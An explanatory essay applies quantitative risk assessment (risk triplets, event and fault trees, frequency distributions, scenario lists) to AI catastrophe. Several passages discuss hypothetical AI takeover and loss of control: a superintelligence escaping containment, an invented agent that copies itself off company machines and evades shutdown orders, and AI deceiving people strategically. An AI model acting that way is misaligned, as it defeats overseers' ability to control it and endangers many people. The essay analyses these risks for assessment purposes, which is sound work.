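# AI catastrophe risk as a set of scenarios with uncertain frequencies

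## What does it mean to state a risk as scenarios with uncertain frequencies?

Quantitative risk assessment is the practice of stating in numbers what can go wrong in an undertaking, how often, and with what harm. Engineers developed much of it for nuclear power, where they call it probabilistic risk assessment. A widely used definition of risk in the field comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which divides the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. The answer is a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a measure of damage. In the fuller version of the definition, the likelihoods are themselves uncertain.

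Governments have begun to ask AI developers for such assessments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on companies to model and estimate "systemic" risks with state-of-the-art methods, but does not define those methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that there is no consensus on what those methods are.

The gravest of these risks are catastrophes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes harm on this scale as, for example, several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways. Criminals, terrorists or states could misuse it to attack computer networks or build a biological weapon. People could lose control of an AI system and be unable to direct, correct or stop it. Human influence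 could also decline gradually, without any attack, as companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI systems.

### The set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick give their definition at two levels. The first is

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

R is the risk, and the curly brackets mean "the set of". N is the number of scenarios, and i is the number of a particular one. sᵢ is a description of scenario i, pᵢ is its probability, and xᵢ is the damage it would do. A scenario here is a category of events. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. The categories should not overlap, or the same event would count twice. The list should also be complete, so Kaplan and Garrick add a residual category for every scenario that nobody has thought of.

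Kaplan and Garrick use the word "hazard" for a list of things that could happen and how bad they would be, without their likelihoods. American nuclear regulators once had little more than this. *WASH-1400*, a history of their early risk studies (Bartel, 2016), describes a 1957 report that gave alarming figures for the worst accident at a civilian reactor but no realistic estimate of its likelihood. Some of the experts consulted refused to give a number because doing so would lend credence to the idea that the likelihood could be estimated.

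Much of the literature on AI catastrophe is at a similar stage. Jackson and colleagues describe most of it as qualitative, with increasingly sophisticated scenarios and few methods for putting probabilities on them. Developers do produce numbers, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which applies the triplet to AI, points out that published estimates largely measure what a model can do. A score on a test of hacking skill is an input to a risk assessment, but it is not a likelihood of harm and doesn't account for who would use the skill or against whom. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) goes further and has assessors give each scenario a level of harm and one of nine levels of likelihood over a fixed period, which amounts to a first-level triplet with a band in place of an exact pᵢ.

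### Three scenarios and a risk curve

Suppose an assessment lists three scenarios. In A, an AI-aided cyberattack cuts power to a region's hospitals and 1,000 people die. In B, an engineered pathogen kills 100,000 before health authorities contain it. In C, a worse pathogen escapes containment and kills 10 million. The scenarios and figures are invented, and each frequency is assumed to be known for now.

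| Scenario | Frequency (per year) | Deaths | Frequency of at least this many deaths (per year) | Expected deaths (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.0111 | 10 |
| B | 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.0011 | 100 |
| C | 0.0001 | 10,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |

The fourth column gives the values of the risk curve, which shows how often harm of at least a given size occurs. Each value is the sum of the frequencies of all scenarios that cause at least that much harm. Only C kills 10 million, so the frequency of at least 10 million deaths is 0.0001 a year. Both B and C kill at least 100,000, which gives 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011. All three kill at least 1,000, which gives 0.0111, or about once in 90 years. Plotted against the number of deaths, these values form a descending staircase. Kaplan and Garrick treat the staircase as an approximation to a smooth curve, since each scenario covers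 a range of outcomes. Only C is a catastrophe, so the frequency of catastrophe is the height of the curve at its right-hand end.

The last column multiplies frequency by deaths, and its total is 1,110 expected deaths a year. No year in this invented world has 1,110 deaths, though many people would call that figure the risk. About 99 years in 100 have no deaths, and the rest have a thousand or far more. Scenario C accounts for 90 percent of the total but fewer than one in a hundred of the events. About nine centuries in ten would pass without B or C, and such a century would have perhaps one or two thousand deaths, while the average implies 111,000. A government would prepare quite differently for a cause that killed exactly 1,110 people every year, even though the expected deaths would be the same.

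Kaplan and Garrick therefore reject the formula "probability times consequence" and prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. Multiplication can give a rare disaster and a frequent mishap the same value, though the two are, in their words, "clearly not the same thing at all". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) had already illustrated the problem by comparing an accident that happens every year and kills one person with an accident that happens once in 10,000 years and kills 10,000. Both average one death a year, but the public minds the large accident more. In the same chapter, the study still defined risk as frequency times magnitude, though it presented its main results as curves.

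Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, grants that the product can inform a decision-maker who focuses on average losses, but finds it insufficient for one who is averse to risk and gives extra weight to the extremes. Kaplan and Garrick show how to reduce a curve to a single number by weighting each level of damage according to how much the decision-maker minds it. They urge caution because this loses so much information, and they object to starting from the single number because nobody can recover the curve from it. Curves can also cross. If a policy made A rarer and C more common, neither the old risk nor the new one would simply be larger.

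Deaths need not be the only measure of damage. Kaplan and Garrick allow the damage x to have several components, such as lives and property, in which case the risk curve becomes a surface. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's team kept early deaths, early illnesses, later health effects and property damage separate, partly because people disagree about what a life is worth in dollars. An AI assessment would also need to allow for several measures, because a gradual loss of human influence might kill nobody and so would not appear on a curve drawn for deaths alone.

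### Event trees and fault trees

The frequencies in the example were made up. Reactor analysts in the early 1970s also had no meltdowns to count after some 200 reactor-years of American commercial operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The *Reactor Safety Study* was the first full-scope attempt to calculate the frequency of meltdowns instead. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which took 60 people three years and about four million dollars. His team broke a meltdown into smaller failures that engineers had seen, then combined them using two kinds of diagram.

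An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, the event that starts a scenario. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's simplified illustration, a large pipe in the cooling system breaks. The analyst then considers the plant's defences in the order they matter: electric power, emergency cooling of the core, removal of radioactivity, and the containment building. Each either works or fails, so the tree forks four times and has 16 possible paths. Many of these are physically impossible. None of the other systems can run without electricity, so the analyst removes the forks after a power failure, which eliminates nearly half of the paths. To find the frequency of a remaining path, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the pipe break by the probability of each success or failure along the path, given what has already happened.

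A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of electric power to the safety systems, and works backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The safety systems need alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls that switch it on. Losing either one causes the failure, so the tree joins the two losses with an OR gate, and their probabilities very nearly add. If each is 0.001, the total is about 0.002. Alternating current can come from the public grid or from diesel generators on the site, so it is lost only if both fail. The tree joins those two failures with an AND gate, and their probabilities multiply.

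The probabilities can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. If one flood can cut the grid connection and disable the generators, the true probability of losing both is much larger than the product. Rasmussen's team called such cases common mode failures, put a great deal of effort into finding them, and considered them the most uncertain part of the work.

*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan 1997) describes event trees as "outgoing" because they spread out from an initiating event, and fault trees as "incoming" because they converge on an outcome. The reactor team used event trees to lay out the accident sequences and fault trees to estimate most of the probabilities at the forks. They estimated that each reactor would have a core melt about once in 20,000 years, and that few of these accidents would kill many people. Their estimates of the yearly chance of an accident per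 reactor give three points on a risk curve: 1 in 3 million for ten or more early deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in 100 million for 1,000 or more.

The team did not estimate the risk of sabotage, because it found no convincing way to work out the probability that someone would attempt it. This omission matters for AI risk because every scenario of deliberate misuse also depends on someone choosing to act.

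### Uncertainty about the frequencies

The study's weakest point was that it understated the uncertainty in its results. Its failure rates for components such as pumps and valves typically had ranges in which the highest value was 10 or 100 times the lowest. The team represented each rate as a distribution, combined the distributions by random sampling, and judged the final probabilities to be accurate within a factor of five either way. Bartel recounts that a 1978 review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis strongly endorsed the method but found that the study had understated its uncertainties. In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its support for the executive summary.

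Kaplan and Garrick wrote with that criticism in mind. They observe that anyone who presents a risk curve is soon asked, "How confident are you in the curve?" If the heights of the curve already express degrees of confidence, the question seems to be about confidence in one's confidence, and has no clear answer. They resolve this by separating two ideas that are often both called "probability".

A *frequency* is the result of repeated trials. It is a fact about the world, even if the trials are imaginary or still to come. A *probability* is a degree of belief. To give degrees of belief a scale, Kaplan and Garrick picture a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. They define a probability of 0.632 as the confidence a person has in drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. Someone who gives a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow has the same confidence in the horse, though the race will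 happen only once.

A coin that may be bent shows how the two ideas work together. Someone asked for the chance of heads on the next toss can give one number. Asked what fraction of 10,000 tosses will come up heads, the same person has to give a range of fractions, some more believable than others. The range contains more information, because averaging over it gives the single number, while the single number isn't enough to work out the range.

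For a risk, Kaplan and Garrick imagine taking the same course of action a great many times and counting how often each scenario occurs. Whether that makes sense for something that could happen only once is a matter of dispute. Granted that it does, the count is a frequency, φᵢ (the Greek letter phi), and since nobody has run the experiment, nobody knows its value. The second-level definition is therefore

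R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ)}

The scenario sᵢ and the damage xᵢ are as before, but pᵢ(φᵢ) replaces the single number pᵢ. This is a probability distribution over the unknown frequency φᵢ of scenario i, or frequency distribution for short. The area under it between any two values is the probability that the true frequency lies between them. If the damage is also uncertain, a joint distribution pᵢ(φᵢ, xᵢ) covers both.

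Suppose the assessors are no longer sure that scenario C has a frequency of 0.0001 a year. They give a probability of 50 percent to 0.00001, 45 percent to 0.0001, and 5 percent to 0.001. (A real assessment would use a continuous distribution.) The frequencies of A and B stay fixed, and each possible frequency for C produces its own risk curve.

| Frequency of C (per year) | Probability | At least 1,000 deaths (per year) | At least 100,000 deaths (per year) | At least 10 million deaths (per year) | Expected deaths (per year) |
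|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 50% | 0.01101 | 0.00101 | 0.00001 | 210 |
| 0.0001 | 45% | 0.0111 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 1,110 |
| 0.001 | 5% | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 10,110 |

There are now three curves instead of one. They almost meet at 1,000 deaths because scenario A, whose frequency is fixed, accounts for most of the frequency there. At 10 million deaths, the highest frequency is a hundred times the lowest. Kaplan and Garrick would assign each curve a level of confidence. For example, these assessors are 95 percent confident that single events killing 10 million people or more occur no more than 0.0001 times a year.

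The average frequency of C across the three possibilities is still exactly 0.0001, so the expected toll at the first level is still 1,110 deaths a year. At the second level, the assessors think it as likely as not that the expected toll is only 210, and 45 percent of the 1,110 comes from a possibility to which they give a probability of one in twenty. A single curve would not have shown them that finding out which frequency is correct could lower the estimate by a factor of five or raise it by a factor of nine, which is a reason to pay for research.

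Waiting to see whether a rare scenario occurs would reveal little about its frequency. Kaplan and Garrick update probability distributions for frequencies with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose scenario C does not occur for a hundred years. At a frequency of 0.001 a year, a century without it would still have about a 90 percent chance, so the probability of that frequency falls only from 5 percent to about 4.6 percent.

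The example contains two sorts of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation and remains even when the frequency is known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and evidence can reduce it. Paté-Cornell illustrates the difference with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a known chance of one in six, but the result of a roll is still uncertain. If the die may be loaded, the chances themselves are unknown. In the example, uncertainty about whether C will strike next year, given a frequency of 0.0001, is aleatoric, and uncertainty about whether 0.0001 is the right frequency is epistemic.

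Touzet and colleagues judge the uncertainty about advanced AI to be largely epistemic. There is little history to draw on, and outside researchers often cannot examine the systems. Developers also lack a full design for a model's internal workings, because training produces them rather than an engineer. Rasmussen's team could analyze a reactor as a set of pumps, pipes and valves with failure records from other industries, but a language model cannot be divided into parts like these. Its worst scenarios are therefore likely to have distributions at least as wide as the one for C.

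Kaplan and Garrick claimed that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same distributions. That is easier to believe for a turbine with years of operating records than for an AI catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues describe a field in which experts disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key quantities. With so little evidence to settle these disagreements, two careful teams could draw very different families of curves.

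## How is a list of AI catastrophe scenarios drawn up?

The worked example above began with three ready-made scenarios. Real assessors have to write the list themselves, and teams that use different starting points produce different lists. They can start from a plan and look for departures from it, or from a catastrophe and look for its causes. They can also start from the properties of an AI system, from the people who are supposed to control it, or from what others have written.

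### Departures from a success scenario

In quantitative risk assessment, finding scenarios is called scenario structuring. The analyst first describes a success scenario, in which everything goes to plan, and then looks for points where events could depart from it. Each departure is an initiating event. An event tree drawn from that point shows the possible outcomes, many of them harmless.

In one possible success scenario, an AI developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities, protects its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), releases it with safeguards, watches how people use it, and withdraws it if something goes wrong. Events could depart from this scenario if training gave the model a goal that nobody intended, the tests missed a dangerous ability, or a thief copied the weights. A stolen copy might reach a group that wants to build a biological weapon or one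 that runs online scams, so the same departure can lead to either a catastrophe or a nuisance.

Reactor analysts can use the engineering design to define success. AI analysts have no agreed plan, and people disagree even about what outcome it should lead to. A kind AI that takes over the world is a departure from success if success means that people stay in charge, but not if it only means that they are alive and well. A slow decline in human influence may also contain no single step that an analyst could mark as the point of departure.

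The engineer Yacov Haimes developed another method, hierarchical holographic modelling, in which the analyst describes a system from several viewpoints, such as the technical, organisational and legal, and looks for risks from each. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, treated this as one more way of structuring scenarios and noticed that different methods can produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem. They saw no practical harm in that but found it "a bit awkward conceptually". The original definition of risk included the set of scenarios, so two teams who studied the same reactor by different methods would, by definition, have found two different risks.

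Kaplan and colleagues therefore redefined risk in terms of a "true" set of scenarios that belongs to the problem itself, rather than any particular list. An analyst's list is an approximation to that set. Two surveyors can divide a field differently, one into strips and the other into squares, and should still agree on its area. Similarly, two lists that each cover everything without overlaps should lead to nearly the same risk curve, and if they don't, at least one of them contains a mistake.

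The amendment is easier to apply to a reactor than to AI. Reactor analysts can check a list against the plant's drawings and against accidents and near misses at similar plants. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to help judge how close a list is to the true set.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) was an early attempt to analyze AI catastrophe the way engineers analyze a meltdown. It examines one type of scenario from the literature of the time. In it, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. The seed AI produces a succession of more intelligent AIs, a process called takeoff, until one or more are superintelligent, meaning significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The resulting superintelligence has a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher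 Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

Barrett and Baum put the catastrophe at the top of a fault tree and worked down to six conditions joined by an AND gate, so the catastrophe occurs only if all six hold. Three concern how an AI could gain enough power to cause it. It must be possible for a seed AI to become superintelligent, somebody must build one, and containment must fail. The other three concern what the AI does with that power. People must fail to give it safe goals, it must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and it must not be deterred from acting on unsafe ones.

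The tree divides three of these conditions further: a seed AI is built, containment fails, and human attempts to make the goals safe fail. A seed AI could have a new design or copy a human brain. Copying a brain requires successfully scanning it, translating the scan into a digital model, and then running the model. The tree lists three kinds of attempt to make the goals safe (mathematical proof, training during takeoff, and anything else). Each can fail for five reasons: nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can come before or during takeoff, so this part of the tree has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries at the bottom. Barrett and Baum placed small residual "other" categories at several points in the tree, not only at the end of the list.

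Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because many quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They were also uncertain about the structure of the fault tree, because nobody knew whether measures built in before takeoff and measures taken during it were each sufficient for safe goals or whether both were necessary. The tree needs an AND gate if either set is sufficient, since goal safety then fails only when both sets fail, and an OR gate if both are necessary, since one failure is then enough. Barrett and Baum drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?" and proposed giving each version a probability.

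The choice of gate can affect the result more than the probabilities assigned to each failure. Suppose each of the two sets of measures has a 10 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent. The chance that goal safety fails is 1 percent with an AND gate and 19 percent with an OR gate. Analysts who think the two gates equally likely to be correct would report the average, 10 percent, which is wrong whichever gate is correct.

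Barrett and Baum's description of containment shows how easy it is to get such a choice wrong. They first write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but then restate this with *and*. The second version fits their definition better, since a superintelligence that stays contained has no decisive advantage.

As a list, the model is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers only one type of catastrophe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes a route in which people deliberately put highly capable models in charge of critical systems and then lose control of them. That could happen without a seed AI or a takeoff, so the tree leaves it out. Barrett and Baum did not claim to cover everything and expected others to revise their model, but an assessor who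 treated their six conditions as complete would miss such cases and underestimate the risk.

### Properties of the system

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto and colleagues aim for breadth. They start from the AI system being assessed and sort its relevant properties, which they call aspects, into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as reasoning and planning. Domain knowledge is the information it has on subjects such as human psychology or software weaknesses. Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as network access. Impact domains are the areas where harm occurs: individuals, society and the biosphere.

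There are four further levels below these categories: groups of aspects, single aspects, clusters of hazards, and particular hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues designed the upper levels to cover the field broadly. The particular hazards are only examples, and assessors have to add those that apply to the system they are assessing.

To find scenarios, the assessor takes one aspect of the system at a time and imagines it at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed. For instance, the assessor might ask how good the system would have to be at coordinating different kinds of reasoning before it could deceive people strategically. The assessor also looks for harm the system could cause by succeeding at something harmful or by failing at something useful. The assessor then checks combinations of aspects, because two that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

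The assessor then traces pathways forward from a property of the system, through its effects on society, to a harm. The assessor also works backward from a harm to properties that could cause it. The forward trace works like an event tree and the backward trace like a fault tree, but these pathways pass through markets, institutions and public opinion, for which engineers have not recorded failure rates.

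The framework therefore uses bands of likelihood and severity, which may each span a factor of ten. Assessors record their evidence and assumptions at each step, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. The framework covers many pathways at the expense of depth on any one. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is reasonable for a search, since assessors cannot estimate even a rough likelihood for a scenario that nobody has listed.

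The categories overlap by design, because real hazards cross boundaries and strict divisions could hide how they interact. One of the framework's examples adapts phishing, the use of deceptive messages to gain access to a computer, from a public catalogue of hacking techniques. The framework puts an AI-written message aimed at a particular person under knowledge of psychology, but the same attack could also go under the ability to persuade or access to email. Listing it under all three gives analysts more chances to notice it, but if its frequency is 0.01 a year, an analyst who adds up the three entries will get 0.03.

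### Control relationships

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the relationships through which people are supposed to keep a system safe. It is based on STAMP, a theory by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that treats accidents as failures of control. A system can cause a disaster even when every part works as designed, because someone gave the wrong command or acted on a mistaken understanding of what was happening.

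In an STPA, the analyst first lists the losses to avoid, such as mass deaths, and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as an AI agent acting outside its approved limits while its operators cannot stop it. The analyst then draws a control diagram. For a frontier AI system, the diagram might have a regulator at the top, followed by the developer, a team of operators, and the AI. Commands pass down the levels and information passes back up.

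For each command the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Take an order to shut the system down:

- Nobody gives the order when it is needed.
- Somebody gives it when it does harm, for example while the AI is running a hospital's equipment.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong sequence.
- It ends too soon or lasts too long, as when operators stop some copies of the AI and leave others running.

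In the last step, the analyst works out how each failure could happen. Operators might give no order because their monitoring software did not raise an alarm, or the alarm went to a team without the authority to act. The analyst also considers how a correct order could have no effect.

An important advantage of this approach for AI is that the analyst can treat a language model as a single box, without having to divide it into parts, and concentrate on the people and rules around it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* uses the approach to study what leads to loss of control. It also draws on a 2018 scheme that classifies global catastrophes by the critical systems they affect, how they spread, and how prevention and mitigation fail. The third criterion is close to what STPA is used to examine, but the first two would group the same events differently.

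STPA can supply the scenarios for a risk assessment but not their frequencies. Which scenarios it finds depends on what the analyst includes in the diagram. A terrorist who runs a downloaded model may have perfect control of it, so to find that scenario, the analyst has to include the developer's decision to publish the weights and anyone who could have prevented their publication.

### Lists gathered from the literature

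Analysts can also collect scenarios that others have described. According to a Russian-language news report of November 2026, *95 сценариев экзистенциальных рисков, связанных с ИИ* ("95 scenarios of existential risks linked to AI"), researchers examined 3,184 documents and kept 58 that described in detail how AI could cause human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, or a total dystopia. They drew 95 scenarios from these documents and sorted them into eight categories in three groups.

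In the first group, AI gradually takes control of the future. One uncontrolled system may come to dominate, several may coordinate, or people may hand over their authority little by little until they cannot take it back. In the second, a few people hold power through AI, either in totalitarian regimes or through extreme inequality after machines displace many workers. In the third, AI increases people's power to destroy, through dangerous new technologies or automated war.

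The researchers wrote out a sequence of events for each family of scenarios. Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, one of the researchers, expects this to let experts judge how realistic each step is and watch for early signs. The sequences also make the list more useful for risk assessment than a set of names would be, because an analyst needs steps to assign probabilities to. The number of scenarios in a category reflects how much has been written about it, and the researchers stress that it does not indicate how likely the category is.

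A review's list also depends on which documents it includes. *Solving the Right Problem*, a systematic review of the same subject by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, includes documents that develop an account of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe or a way of classifying such accounts. It excludes documents that only cite someone else's. Excluding these reduces repetition but doesn't eliminate it, because two authors can independently develop much the same scenario.

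The MIT AI Risk Repository contains far more repetition and has a different purpose. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe a database of 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, an average of about 23 each. They built it partly because people in the field can use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains that the database sorts each risk by cause and by subject. The subjects form seven domains and 24 subdomains, one of which is "false or misleading information".

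The repository is useful for finding hazards that an assessor has forgotten, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend it for that. It would make a very poor scenario set, because it can count the same hazard many times. If 30 frameworks mention AI-aided cyberattacks, the repository may hold 30 entries for them, and the sum of their frequencies would depend on how popular the topic is as well as on the risk.

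The sources used for a list can shape it as much as the method does. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* mentions other classifications based on academic literature, expert workshops, laws and standards, government policies, or past incidents. A classification based only on past incidents cannot include a kind of catastrophe that has never occurred.

### Overlap, detail and harm

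To calculate a risk curve, an analyst needs a set of scenarios close to a mathematical partition, which *The Holistic Risk Analysis and Modelling (HoRAM) method* (Colombo, 2019) defines as an exhaustive set of mutually exclusive alternatives whose probabilities add up to 1. Whether anyone can show that a list is exhaustive is a separate problem. The lists differ a good deal in how far they meet the other requirements.

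| List | Are the entries exclusive? | Are they at one level of detail? | Do they share a measure of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence fault tree | No, several causes can act together | Within a layer, roughly, apart from "other" entries | No, "major global catastrophe" has no definition |
| System aspects | No, by design | Five levels, but assessors fill in the lowest ones | Yes, a severity scale covering several kinds of harm |
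| STPA | Not always, one accident can involve several unsafe commands | Depends on the control diagram | Depends on the losses the analyst chooses |
| 95 existential scenarios | No, the categories can overlap | Broad families with particular scenarios inside them | No, there are three different outcomes |
| MIT repository | No, it collects overlapping frameworks | No, the frameworks differ in detail | No |

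Colombo argues that, among traditional methods, only an event tree guarantees a partition by construction, because no event can follow two of its paths. A fault tree contains only failures, so it omits the mixtures of success and failure that an event tree would list. Its causes can also coincide. For example, an AI might have unsafe goals both because the theory was wrong and because the code had a bug, which would put one catastrophe under two of Barrett and Baum's headings. Three causes that can each be present or absent make eight mutually exclusive combinations, and an analyst needs to use these combinations to add up frequencies.

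The categories in the 95-scenario review can overlap in a similar way. People might gradually hand over authority to AI systems until one system dominates, or an AI might use an automated war to take control. Each of these is a single chain of events that fits more than one category. The categories become separate scenarios only if the analyst adds a rule, such as classifying every catastrophe by the first thing that went wrong.

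Colombo also considers a uniform level of detail essential to a balanced analysis. Suppose a list has one entry for an engineered pandemic, with a frequency of 0.001 a year, and ten entries for different kinds of AI takeover, at 0.0001 a year each. The pandemic and takeover as a whole are equally frequent. But if assessors rank the entries one by one, the pandemic comes first and each kind of takeover, at a tenth of the frequency, falls into a lower band. If they count entries, takeover appears ten times as important. Comparisons should therefore use the total frequency of each group, which stays the same however finely the group is divided, provided the entries do not overlap.

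Disagreement about harm is harder to resolve because it is partly about values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) examines routes to extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment together, without estimating the probability of extinction. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, include only events that kill all or almost all humans. The scenarios on their list can therefore be compared on one measure of damage, but the list excludes futures in which everyone survives disempowered.

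For their model, Barrett and Baum assumed that an AI with the power to dominate humanity is not in itself a catastrophe, and acknowledged that others would dispute this. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides loss of control into three degrees, called Deviation, Bounded and Strict. An analyst can use these to grade the loss itself, but not to compare it with a number of deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues make such comparisons possible by placing different kinds of harm on common severity levels, which requires someone to judge which harms are equally bad.

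### One loss of control, divided in two ways

Suppose a company's AI agent improves its successors until one of them is superintelligent and has goals that its designers did not intend. It copies itself to computers outside the company. Its operators fail to shut it down, and it kills millions of people. Now suppose this scenario occurs 100 times.

An analyst could use Barrett and Baum's tree to sort the scenarios by the main reason the goals were unsafe, or use STPA to sort them by what went wrong with the shutdown order. The table shows both groupings, with invented numbers and only three entries from each method.

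| Why the goals were unsafe | Nobody gave the order | The order came too late | The order missed some copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The theory was wrong | 20 | 15 | 5 | **40** |
| The implementation was faulty | 15 | 10 | 5 | **30** |
| An adversary interfered | 10 | 5 | 15 | **30** |
| **Total** | **45** | **30** | **25** | **100** |

The first analyst would report the right-hand column and the second would report the bottom row. Each list has no overlapping entries and adds up to 100, but no entry in one corresponds to an entry in the other. A reviewer who combined all six entries would count each catastrophe twice, for a total of 200.

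The lists also draw attention to different remedies. The largest entry in the first list is a mistake in theory, which research on AI goals might prevent, and the largest in the second is an order that nobody gave, which better monitoring might prevent. An analyst could preserve both pieces of information by keeping all nine cells, but would then need nine frequencies for a scenario that has never happened.

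## Can such a list be shown to be complete?

Both lists in the last example added up to 100 because the invented record contained exactly 100 catastrophes. Real assessors have no such total to check their lists against. Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* turned this into a general objection. In Kaplan and Garrick's paraphrase, they argued that every risk analysis is incomplete because things can go wrong in infinitely many ways and every list is finite. Someone who makes this objection may accept every scenario on the list and still distrust the total because other scenarios are missing.

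Kaplan and Garrick accepted the critics' point about the method but rejected their conclusion that nobody should build reactors. The alternatives to reactors also have unlisted consequences, so an incomplete list is no reason to prefer one option to another. This argument works if the unlisted risks are about the same size for every option, but they may not be. By 1981 people had been burning coal for electricity for about a century, so they had had much more time to discover its harms than those of nuclear power. Similarly, when a company decides whether to release a new kind of AI system or continue with an older one, people have had less time to discover the new system's risks.

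### A category for everything else

Kaplan and Garrick's other answer was to add a residual category for every scenario not otherwise listed, which makes any list logically complete. They admit that this looks like a trick but argue that it improves the question. Analysts can never satisfy a critic who asks about things they have not thought of, but they can look for evidence about the residual category's probability, as they would for any other entry.

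It is easy to write a logically complete list, such as one with two entries, "engineered pandemic" and "everything else". But its users need to know what "everything else" includes, because they cannot test for an unnamed danger, design a specific defence against it or say how many people it would kill.

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a page in TU Delft's online textbook, still teaches the residual category as the usual way to deal with an infinite number of scenarios. The page's worked example shows how easily the category can be left out. It lists four things that could go wrong with a bridge, with probabilities that add up to 0.25, and assigns the remaining 0.75 to normal operation, at no cost. A ship hitting the bridge is not on the list, so it could only be counted as normal operation.

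### What a clean record is worth

Kaplan and Garrick propose using as evidence the fact that no scenario in the residual category has happened yet. They treat this as a count of zero events and apply Bayes' theorem to it. They do not specify a prior (the distribution the assessor starts with), so the following calculation uses a common one.

Suppose unlisted scenarios occur at random with a constant frequency of φ per year. The probability of seeing none in T years is then e^(−φT), which is close to 1 if φ is small and close to 0 if φT is large. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for assessors who want to put in as little information of their own as possible, is proportional to 1/√φ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two:

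p(φ | no events in T years) ∝ φ^(−1/2) e^(−φT)

Rescaled so that its total probability is 1, this is a gamma distribution with mean 0.5/T. Its 95th percentile is about 1.92/T, so the assessor is 95 percent confident that the frequency is no higher than that.

| Record without an event | Mean frequency | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 reactor-years | 0.00005 per reactor-year | 0.00019 per reactor-year |
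| 4 years of a new kind of AI | 0.125 per year | 0.48 per year |

After four years without an unlisted catastrophe, the assessor would estimate an average of one every eight years, and could not rule out a rate of nearly one every two years.

The first row gives a rate for a single reactor and the second gives a rate for the whole world. If 400 reactors had built up the 10,000 reactor-years over 25 years, the worldwide mean would be 400 × 0.00005 = 0.02 per year, so the AI figure is about six times as high rather than 2,500 times. Assessors cannot lengthen the AI record by counting copies of the system. A thousand copies running for four years make 4,000 copy-years and lower the mean to 0.000125 per copy per year, but the total across all thousand copies is still 0.125 per year.

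Most of that 0.125 comes from the prior. An assessor who starts by treating all frequencies as equally likely gets a mean of 1/T, or 0.25. Another might start with a mean of 0.001, using a prior equivalent to 500 years without an event, and would end up at 0.5/504, or about 0.00099. After the same four years, their estimates differ by a factor of about 250. A much longer record would bring them closer together. After 10,000 years without an event, their estimates would be 0.0001 and 0.000048, which is close enough for most purposes.

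The estimated total also depends on the number of categories. If the assessor divides "everything else" into ten kinds of unknown catastrophe and gives each its own Jeffreys prior, each has a mean of 0.125 per year and the total is 1.25, even though nothing about the world has changed. The assessor can avoid this by setting a prior for the total first and then dividing it among the categories, but must then explain where that prior came from.

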